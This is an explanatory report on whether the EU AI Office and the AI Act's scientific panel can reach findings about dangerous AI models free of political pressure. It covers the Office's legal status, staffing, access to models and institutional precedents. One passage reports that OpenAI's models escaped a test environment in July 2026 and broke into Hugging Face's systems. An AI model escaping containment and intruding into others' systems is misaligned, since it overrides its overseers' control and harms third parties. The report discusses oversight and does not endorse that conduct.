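# The independence of the EU AI Office and the AI Act's scientific panel

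## What are the AI Office and the scientific panel, and what would independence mean for them?

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The scientific panel is a group of 60 outside experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 to advise the Office. The panel can also send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU. The Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. This raises a question of independence because the Office must judge whether models are dangerous, while DG CONNECT also has the job of promoting the development and use of AI in Europe.

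### What the law asks of model providers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The provider is the company or other body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

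*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets basic duties for every provider. A provider must document how it trained and tested its model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

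Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for a risk specific to the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. A model is normally classed as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Providers of these models have extra duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The provider therefore runs the first tests of a dangerous model and initially holds much of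 the evidence that the AI Office or the panel would want.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

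The European Commission plans to start with talks between the AI Office and a provider, and to use formal powers such as fines only when talks are not enough. Its FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the Commission's "first tool of choice". Most of the relevant providers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that they can use to show that they meet the rules. The AI Office will therefore probably form many of its views about models in conversations that outsiders never see.

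### Who advises and who decides

The Commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission. Together they form the College, which takes the Commission's formal decisions. Permanent departments such as DG CONNECT work under them. DG CONNECT's double role has a basis in the AI Act, whose first article names both the uptake of AI and protection against its harms as purposes of the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also presents the law as part of a package with measures to strengthen investment and innovation. The AI Office does some promotion too. According to the European Commission, it has launched a call for European AI providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs.

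In law, the AI Office is barely separate from the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and requires references to the AI Office to be read as references to the Commission. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both provisions remain after the July 2026 changes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the clause that gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but remains free to organise its own departments.

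The scientific panel is an advisory body. Under *Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its tasks are to warn of systemic risks, help develop ways of testing models, advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and support national authorities that ask for help. It has no power of its own to demand a company's documents or penalise anyone. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until ten months after providers' new duties began.

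The AI Board and the Advisory Forum also have a place in the system. The Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office must inform it before using the Commission's powers in response to an alert, and must consult it before evaluating a model. The Board cannot veto either step, and the AI Office runs its secretariat, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII* shows. The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the Board the views of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. Some EU agencies, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA, have permanent seats on it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Companies with a stake in the rules may sit on the Forum, whereas members of the scientific panel may not work for a provider.

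### Findings and decisions

A finding is a factual judgement about a model or a risk. For example, a finding might be that a model can break into a computer network without human help, or that its safeguards fail under a certain kind of attack. A decision is what the Commission does in response to a finding.

The alert procedure partly separates the panel's assessment of a model from the decision to act on it. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission "may" then use its powers but has no duty to. The AI Office evaluates the alert and either launches a measure or closes the file.

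Later in the process, a finding can become a legal condition for a decision. The Commission may require a provider to mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission makes both the finding and the decision at this stage. If it would rather not act, it has an incentive not to reach the finding, because without one it can avoid having to defend its inaction.

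Suppose the AI Office's testers conclude that a model gives real help to people planning an attack on a power grid. The Commission could still leave the model on the market and accept the provider's promise of better safeguards, which the AI Act allows the Commission to make binding. It might do so because hospitals depend on the model, or because of a trade dispute with the United States. Critics could call that decision weak and cite the testers' finding against it. But if the testers described the same help as "limited" in their report because the trade dispute was at a delicate stage, the Commission would not have to justify its decision, since there would be no serious risk on record.

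Changes in the law are a separate issue. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the AI Act in the name of simplification when they adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers may reduce companies' duties for political reasons, and doing so is not evidence that anyone has altered a judgement about a model.

Findings and decisions sometimes overlap. Words like "serious" and "acceptable" imply a judgment about how much harm people should tolerate, so an expert who calls a risk acceptable has already made part of the decision. The purely factual findings are limited to what the model did in testing, how often, and with which safeguards switched on.

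### Three kinds of independence

Formal independence is independence guaranteed by law, and the panel's members have a good deal of it. They must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", a phrase wide enough to cover the Commission as well as AI companies, and they must publish declarations of interest. The AI Office has no such guarantee in the AI Act. *Article 64*, the article on the Office, has only two sentences in the European Commission's text, which state that the Commission will build up expertise through the Office and that member states will help. The Office's officials answer to superiors inside the Commission, like officials in any other department.

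Practical independence depends on staff, money and access to evidence. Even an expert whom nobody may instruct can achieve little without documents. The panel has to ask the AI Office for a provider's internal papers, and the Office can refuse if it judges the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel's rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), also provide pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts are not paid for preparing an alert on the panel's own initiative.

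Intellectual independence is the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion and put it in writing without suffering for it. It can exist inside a hierarchy. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf describes an attempt to protect it in the US intelligence agencies. As ombudsperson for analytic objectivity from 2018, Zulauf examined complaints that analysis had fallen short of legal standards. He quotes Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, promising staff that she would not retaliate against people who failed to tell her what she wanted to hear. Although the analysts were not formally independent of Haines, they had her promise and an ombudsperson to complain to.

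So a body can have one kind of independence and lack another, and reading the statutes can only show whether it has the formal kind. AI Office staff could be frank with their superiors despite having no legal protection from instructions. Panel members could have every legal protection and still assess a model too leniently, perhaps because their two-year terms are renewable and the Commission appoints them.

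### Politicisation

Researchers who study intelligence agencies have long thought about this problem, because those agencies also produce findings for politicians who have already said what they want. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, who wrote *Fixing the Facts* about such cases, defines politicisation as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in an interview about the book, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*. He doesn't count ordinary contact between analysts and policymakers, which any useful agency needs. A Commissioner can therefore ask the AI Office hard questions about a test result without politicising it, as long as the Office doesn't change its answer to suit the Commissioner.

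Rovner's definition of politicisation also covers analysts who colour their findings to fit their own views. This could matter for a panel of AI experts, some of whom will have held strong opinions about AI risk for years. But such bias can arise without pressure from above, and showing it requires different evidence. For the AI Office and the panel, this report therefore uses "politicisation" only for findings shaped by what decision-makers want to hear instead of by the evidence.

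According to Rovner, politicisation happens when the evidence can be read in several ways, and it leads analysts to state their conclusions with more confidence than patchy information can support. Tests of AI models are often ambiguous in this way. If a model fails to produce a working cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A firm conclusion based on limited testing, whether alarming or reassuring, would be a reason to look more closely.

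The crudest form is an order to change a finding, which need not come from a politician. Rovner's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* recounts a 2015 case in which civilian analysts in the US Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that officials at Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the war against ISIS, were "improperly reworking" their conclusions to suggest progress. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, about 50 analysts had complained, and the pressure appeared to come from the command's own intelligence hierarchy. In the AI Office, the equivalent would be a manager who softens an evaluator's report before it reaches the Commissioner. Such orders tend to leave traces, such as earlier drafts and angry colleagues.

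Indirect control doesn't require anyone to change a finding. Whoever appoints the experts can choose people likely to reach the conclusions they want, and whoever sets the agenda can decide which models get scrutinized. A report can be delayed until a trade negotiation is over, or a testing team can be left without the staff to finish its work. Every published finding may be honest, but the damage comes from the findings that were never made. Outsiders can look for it only in patterns of appointments, dates and budgets, which are hard to interpret because a report may be late for ordinary reasons.

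Self-censorship is even harder to detect, because there is no instruction that could leak. An evaluator guesses what superiors want and writes accordingly, or decides that a doubtful case is not worth the trouble. Unless someone admits to it, the best available clue is probably a difference between what a body publishes and what its members say in private, or what outside testers report about the same model.

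Pressure can also lead officials to either understate or overstate a threat. The Central Command complaints concerned a threat that officials had allegedly played down. The threat from Iraq was overstated, and Rovner (2014) holds that pressure from the George W. Bush administration contributed to the flawed intelligence. Europe faces both kinds of pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different digital law, and that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Both sides are entitled to make these demands about decisions, but the demands could also affect findings. Officials who fear a trade war could start to see less danger in American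 models, and officials who want to prove that the AI Act works could start to see more. The AI Office also has its own stake, since the Commission has asked for more staff for it in the 2027 budget, and serious risks make that request easier to justify.

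## Who directs, funds and staffs the AI Office?

The AI Office has a director and about 140 staff, but it has no legal personality or budget of its own. The Commission created it by decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law, and placed it in DG CONNECT. Its staff investigate models and prepare enforcement decisions, which the Commission takes. They also promote the use of AI. They depend on the company that built a model for much of their evidence about it.

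### The Office's legal position

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the "administrative structure" of DG CONNECT, a Commission department, and subject to that department's annual management plan, which sets the department's objectives for the year. The Office must follow the Commission's ordinary internal procedures and, despite its name, is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. It may investigate providers and evaluate their models, but its role in the resulting decisions is "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".

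The AI Act kept this arrangement. Article 3(47), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces alongside Article 64, defines the Office by reference to the 2024 Decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a third paragraph to Article 64 in July 2026 that provides for the Office to have "adequate resources" for enforcement. None of these texts protects the Office's staff from instructions or its head from dismissal.

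The Commission can decide how large the Office is and who leads it because it is free to organise its own departments. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* refers to this freedom as "the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission could probably also move the Office to another department by amending its own 2024 Decision, without a vote in the Parliament or the Council.

Article 101, on fines, mentions the Commission but not the AI Office. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. AI Office staff will presumably draft those findings, since preparing decisions is their job, but the Commission sends them in its own name. The Commission also informs the AI Board of fines "as appropriate".

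The July 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, and the new Articles 75a to 75d refer to the Office adopting decisions and imposing fines. "AI Office" in these articles still means the Commission, because lawmakers did not change the definition in Article 3(47). The Office therefore still does not decide in its own right, although the new wording could suggest that it does. The Commission decides internally who signs.

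### From evaluator to College

Matthieu Delescluse heads the AI Safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported his appointment in December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. His superior, Lucilla Sioli, became director of the AI Office when it opened in June 2024 and was still in post in spring 2026, when civil-society groups wrote to her about the late start of the Advisory Forum (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). Sioli works under Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015. The department had 852 staff in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, so the AI Office makes up roughly a sixth of it. Viola works under Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for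 technological sovereignty.

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network in 6 of 20 test attempts. The evaluators in the AI Safety unit record the six successes, and that number would be hard to change without leaving a trace, but the wording around it is easier to alter. Someone has to decide whether 6 out of 20 shows a serious ability or an unreliable one, and the head of unit will edit the sentence that says so, as any manager would. An evaluator who expects trouble may choose milder wording before anyone asks for it.

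The director divides staff and time between the safety unit and units that work on innovation. She may also want more testing before a report moves forward. Asking for another 50 attempts is often good science, because 20 is a small sample, but it is also a defensible way to delay a report until a summit or trade negotiation is over. An outsider who saw only the dates could not tell whether the reason for the delay was scientific or political.

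By the time a case reaches the director-general and the Commissioner, it has usually become a proposal, for instance to demand stronger safeguards or open a formal procedure. Other departments, including those responsible for trade and industry, can comment on the draft. If the Commissioner decides not to take the proposal to the College, the finding behind it may never be published. Articles 64, 88 and 101 do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation that led to no action.

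The College is probably the least likely place for anyone to tamper with evidence. Twenty-seven Commissioners and their advisers would have access to the file, and they can turn down a fine on policy grounds without changing a test result. The risk to findings is greater at lower levels, where fewer people see the drafts and an edit looks like ordinary management. Interference is possible at all of these points, but that doesn't show it has happened.

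The lead scientific adviser could act as a check within the Office. The adviser sits outside the six units, and so could give the director a second opinion on a disputed test. But the adviser belongs to the Office and could be overruled like anyone else in it. The Commission had still not filled the post when Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment, 18 months after the Office opened.

### National authorities and the Treaty argument

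The AI Act requires each member state to name national authorities to enforce the rules on AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, those authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act has no such sentence about the AI Office.

Article 70 is also more specific about resources. National authorities need enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. The 27 member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and people. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can make recommendations. Article 64 provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but doesn't require the Commission to report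 on whether it does.

However, the difference is smaller than it looks, because Article 70 governs how a national authority uses its powers and doesn't require it to be separate from a ministry. Strict wording also hasn't ensured that the authorities exist. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate them and name a single point of contact, but Marcelin counted only eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

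Lawmakers also had a reason to treat the Commission differently, because the EU Treaties already make it independent. Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids Commissioners to take instructions from any government or other body. Article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges member states to respect that independence. It also bars Commissioners from other jobs and allows the Court of Justice to remove one who breaks these duties. On this view, a national authority needs a special guarantee of independence because it may answer to a government that has invested in an AI company, but the Commission's staff don't need one.

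This is a good answer to the fear that the French or German government, or an AI company, might give the AI Office orders, but it doesn't address pressure from within the Commission. The EU's Staff Regulations have the same gap, because they forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, and a Commissioner is inside it. The Commission also has its own political aims, including wider use of AI, so an evaluator's superiors may want a particular result even if they are completely independent of governments.

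The courts offer a second safeguard. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, from the Act's preamble, confirms that the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the AI Act. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A provider that suspects the Commission has exaggerated a danger will see the preliminary findings and can answer them, then go to court if it loses.

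Court review protects companies from findings that are too harsh far better than it protects the public from findings that are too mild. When the Commission understates a danger, the provider has no reason to complain, and there may be no decision for anyone else to challenge. EU law allows actions against an institution that fails to act, but only if it had a duty to act, and the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers. A cautious official could therefore conclude that a mild finding is safer to write.

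### Promoting AI and policing it

Promoting AI is one of the Office's legal tasks. The 2024 Decision requires it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. It must also help other Commission departments to use AI. DG CONNECT has the same mix of aims. The department says in the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* that it enforces the EU's rules on AI and wants Europe to become "a leading continent in AI innovation".

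The Office grew out of DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and Digital Industry. *EU AI Office* (2024), an analysis by the civil-society group CAIDP Europe, calls it a "slight adaptation" of that directorate. Sioli had run the directorate, and much of the new management came from the same department. CAIDP Europe welcomed the Office but regretted the "opacity" around its creation.

The Office now has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Most of the names in the table come from Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Some may be out of date, because Bertuzzi reported in December 2025 that a recent departure would lead to further changes.

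| Unit | Main work | Head, with date of report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | Identifying and testing for systemic risks | Matthieu Delescluse (December 2025) |
| Regulation and Compliance | Applying the AI Act, investigations and penalties | Kilian Gross (June 2024) |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research and robotics | Cécile Huet (June 2024) |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Innovation and policy | Małgorzata Nikowska (June 2024) |
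| AI for Societal Good | Socially useful applications | Martin Bailey (June 2024) |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Medical and biological applications | Not in the 2024 list |

Only the safety and regulation units work mainly on enforcement. When the Office opened, Eunews (2024) reported that the regulation unit would help with investigations and administer penalties, while the safety unit would look for systemic risks in very capable models. The other four units mostly work on research and on promoting the use of AI.

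The Commission's page about the Office also lists initiatives that promote AI, including a 2025 action plan for making Europe an "AI continent", a strategy for wider adoption, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the law that the Office enforces. Proposing such changes is normal for a Commission department, but it means that the director can be working on a plan to make the rules lighter for companies and a decision about whether to investigate one of them in the same week.

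There are decent arguments for combining the two tasks. Officials who fund AI research know the field and its people, and a regulator without that knowledge would be easy to mislead. The two aims may well also support each other in the long run. Europeans may be slower to use AI if they don't trust it, so a serious accident could harm the technology's prospects more than a strict regulator would.

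Growth and safety can still conflict over a single model. If the Office finds a flaw that would take three months to fix, the delay has immediate, easily measured costs for European businesses waiting for the model, while the benefit is preventing an accident that might never have happened. A director who must account for both growth and safety has a reason to hope that the flaw is minor. Unlike the head of a body responsible only for safety, she has to answer for the business costs too.

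The conflict is probably sharpest for European providers. The Office has to supervise Mistral, a French company that makes general-purpose models, while promoting the European AI industry. Politicians add to the pressure. In a parliamentary debate on AI in May 2026, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called for a European "AI defence shield" that would use technology from companies like Mistral, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports. A damaging test result for Mistral would therefore be awkward in a way that one for an American rival would not. One way to look for bias would be to compare how the Office treats similar flaws in European and American models.

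### Staff and money

In spring 2026 Virkkunen told the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

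In late July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a lower figure of 36 people for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The gap might come from departures or from different ways of counting, for example if only one figure includes assistants. By either count, fewer than a third of the Office's staff work in the unit that would produce most findings about dangerous models.

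Thirty-six people is a small staff for this job. The Commission's guidance lists four systemic risks: AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. An even split would leave nine people to cover each risk across every major provider. Testing for biological risk takes different expertise from testing for manipulation, so staff can't simply move between risks as the workload changes. The unit can hire outside evaluators, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

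Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published before Delescluse's appointment, reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025. If it had done so without losing anyone, it would have had at least 160 staff, but some months later Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140". The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half, including the first months of the providers' new duties.

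The Office has nonetheless attracted some strong researchers. Transformer names Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. People with this background are harder to fool, and they may be readier to disagree with a superior because they could find well-paid work elsewhere. But those who hope to work for an AI company later have an incentive to stay on good terms with the industry.

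On 18 May 2026, five MEPs from different political groups (Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin) wrote to the Commission about the Office's resources. The Next Web quotes their warning that the planned growth "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The MEPs were concerned about capacity and did not accuse anyone of interfering with the Office's work. But a staff shortage gives managers more influence over findings, because they have to choose which models to leave untested.

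The Office's money comes from DG CONNECT and from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Under the 2024 Decision, the Office's permanent officials either already worked on AI or were moved from other work by DG CONNECT. The programme's administrative budget pays for staff on other contracts, and its artificial intelligence heading covers operating costs. The Decision gives no sums. It also gives the Office no budget line of its own, so outsiders cannot easily see how much the Commission spends on testing models.

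The main purpose of the AI budget heading is to build up AI in Europe, so safety tests compete with AI projects for money, and the department that manages both is responsible for promoting AI. But the Office doesn't depend on fees from the providers of general-purpose models, so a provider can't threaten its income. This is an advantage over regulators that depend on the industry they supervise.

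Besides adding a paragraph to Article 64, the Digital Omnibus on AI calls on the Commission, in recital 29, to give the Office enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". Permanent posts could also help with independence, since staff whose contracts are about to expire have more to lose from arguing with a manager. But recitals are not binding, and neither the recital nor the new paragraph changes the annual budget procedure or defines "adequate". The recital also leaves the EU's next long-term budget to be decided separately. The Parliament and the member states can therefore still give the Office less than it needs.

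### Access to models

In spring 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, set off a European debate about AI and cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But in late July The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Mythos. The Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to obtain the model "at any cost and as quickly as possible".

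At that point the Commission could ask for access but couldn't require it. Virkkunen told the Parliament that from August, providers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation, ignores a request for documents or gives misleading answers now risks a fine.

The Office learns most of what it knows about a model from the provider, often including the fact that the model exists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The company then supplies documentation, test results and incident reports. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that the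 Office has received information in compliance talks with providers since 2025 and plans to continue or even intensify those talks.

The Office also has other sources of information. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel can send an alert. The Future of Life Institute thinks these outsiders could be important, because the Commission has promised "increased trust" to providers that follow the Code of Practice and will concentrate on checking whether they keep to it. However, outsiders usually see only the public version of a model, whose safeguards may hide what it can do without them. They also don't have the provider's internal logs, which would show how the model behaved during development.

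In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," complained Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI. He was not speaking for the AI Office, which may have known more, but neither the Parliament nor the public had an independent way to find out what had happened inside the test environment.

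The Office would still depend on providers if it were an agency outside the Commission. It would need the same documents and access, and its staff would face the same temptation to stay on good terms with a company whose help they will need again. It might even have less leverage, because a provider may take a request more seriously when a Commissioner backs it. Legal powers reduce the problem but don't remove it. The threat of a fine for misleading information works only if somebody notices the information is misleading, and that takes skilled staff with enough time to run their own tests.

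The Commission has also promised a plan for "structured access" to advanced models, meaning agreed terms on which outside evaluators can examine them. Such terms could make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Their effect would depend on details such as whether evaluators get a version of the model without safeguards, how long they have, and whether the company can read their report before the Commission does.

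Reorganising the AI Office would not close another gap in the Commission's powers. The Future of Life Institute reads the Act's duties for general-purpose models as applying only to providers that place a model on the EU market, either directly or as part of a product. If a company uses its most capable model only inside its own laboratories in California, the Commission may have no right to demand access to it, however dangerous it is.

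## Would the AI Office be more independent somewhere else?

The AI Office would probably be more independent outside the Commission, but most of what would protect its findings doesn't depend on where it sits. The EU has set up some expert bodies outside the Commission, such as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). It has kept others inside, such as the statistical office Eurostat, but written their independence into law. The AI Office has neither kind of protection. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to make it a separate EU body, but dropped the idea in negotiations with the member states.

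### How the Office came to be in the Commission

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include an AI Office. It left enforcement to national authorities and provided for an advisory board chaired by the Commission. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the law, wanted to replace the board with an AI Office that had its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook* describes their plan as "a little short of a new EU agency". Parliament adopted its amendments to the whole law in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

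Under those amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) published in full the following January, the Office would have been "an independent body of the Union". Each country's AI authority would have had one vote on its management board, and the Commission a seat without a vote. The board would have appointed the executive director and adopted the Office's budget and annual public report. The director would not have been allowed to take instructions from any government or other outside body.

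But this independent Office would have been weak. It could have monitored the most capable models, held regular talks with their developers and issued opinions on its own initiative, but it could not have fined a company or taken a model off the market. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023) noted during the negotiations that none of the institutions was asking for enforcement at EU level. Parliament's proposal left the main enforcement powers to national authorities.

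That changed in the autumn, when negotiators were working on specific rules for general-purpose models. The Council Presidency, which negotiates for the member states, concluded that these rules needed more centralised enforcement. Its note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), proposed an AI Office with powers to enforce them, hosted by the Commission to ensure "the most effective use of resources". The draft articles still referred to the "[Commission/AI Office]" because nobody had settled which name the law would use. In the deal reached on 8 December, Parliament gave up the Office's independence and got a far more powerful Office than it had asked for.

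Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told an industry conference in February 2024 that the Commission had offered to house the Office so that it could work alongside the teams enforcing two other laws (Greenacre, 2024, *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*). These were the Digital Services Act (DSA), on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on fair competition in digital markets. The teams already had experts in algorithms, and DG CONNECT also ran the EU's supercomputing work.

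This argument has some merit. Google, for example, is a large platform under both laws and also develops general-purpose models. If it builds a model into its search engine, the same risk can fall under the DSA and the AI Act. The Presidency's draft would have presumed that a platform met its AI Act duties in such cases unless a significant new risk emerged. Judging whether a risk is new is easier when the same department handles both the DSA and the AI Act.

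The expected savings were less certain. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission planned to bring in 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 of its own staff, with no additional money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. At the time, DG CONNECT was also recruiting more than 100 people to enforce the DSA and DMA, and its enforcement teams needed some of the same scarce specialists as the Office.

Lawmakers had agreed on the location before it was clear how much freedom the Office would have there. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, this was still undecided in January 2024, and the Office might have become a mere extension of the unit responsible for the AI Act. The Commission settled the question later that month by placing the Office under DG CONNECT's management plan. In slides that DG CONNECT showed to member states,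 *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024), the Commission promised a new budget line within the Digital Europe Programme, but the decision establishing the Office didn't create one. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because its legal and operational autonomy don't match.

### What the law lets an agency decide

EU case law limits the powers that lawmakers could give a separate AI agency. The main precedent is the Court of Justice's June 1958 ruling in favour of Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's forerunner, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap iron, and Meroni challenged its bill. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can check their use against objective criteria,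 but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because the Treaty made the institution itself responsible for those choices.

Many lawyers took Meroni to mean that EU agencies could have little real power. In January 2014, the Court allowed agencies more discretion in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Lawmakers had given ESMA the power to issue emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary.

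An AI agency could therefore test models and publish the results, since a test report doesn't bind anyone. It could probably also demand documents and fine providers that withheld them. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out in its policy brief *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) that ESMA and the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority can both investigate companies directly and fine them. But ESMA fines credit-rating agencies according to a list of offences and amounts set in law. Article 101 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine and lets the Commission choose the amount, so lawmakers might need to write a tighter scale before an agency could impose these fines.

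The power to take a model off the market would be harder to delegate. Someone has to weigh the model's dangers against the harm done by withdrawing it, which looks much more like the kind of policy choice that must stay with the institutions under Meroni. Lawmakers could narrow the power with strict conditions, as they did for ESMA, but an agency that could act only in a narrowly defined emergency might be of little use against a kind of risk nobody had foreseen. They could also split the work, as they did for new drugs, which the European Medicines Agency assesses before the Commission decides whether to authorise them.

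So Meroni is a weak objection to moving the Office's testing work, where independence from political pressure matters most, though it is a much stronger objection to moving every decision.

### A food agency, a statistical office and a fraud office

The EU created EFSA in response to a failure inside the Commission. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, had probably spread to people. A European Parliament inquiry reported in February 1997 that the Commission had put managing the beef market ahead of public health. It also found that British experts had too much influence in the veterinary committee that advised the Commission. Committees that assessed dangers to consumers had worked under the departments responsible for agriculture and industry, a position similar to the AI Office's today.

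The Commission's first remedy was to move the scientific committees to its consumer-policy department in 1997. Lawmakers went further in 2002 and created EFSA, a separate agency. Its panels of outside scientists assess the risk of a pesticide or food additive, and the Commission and the member states decide whether companies may sell it.

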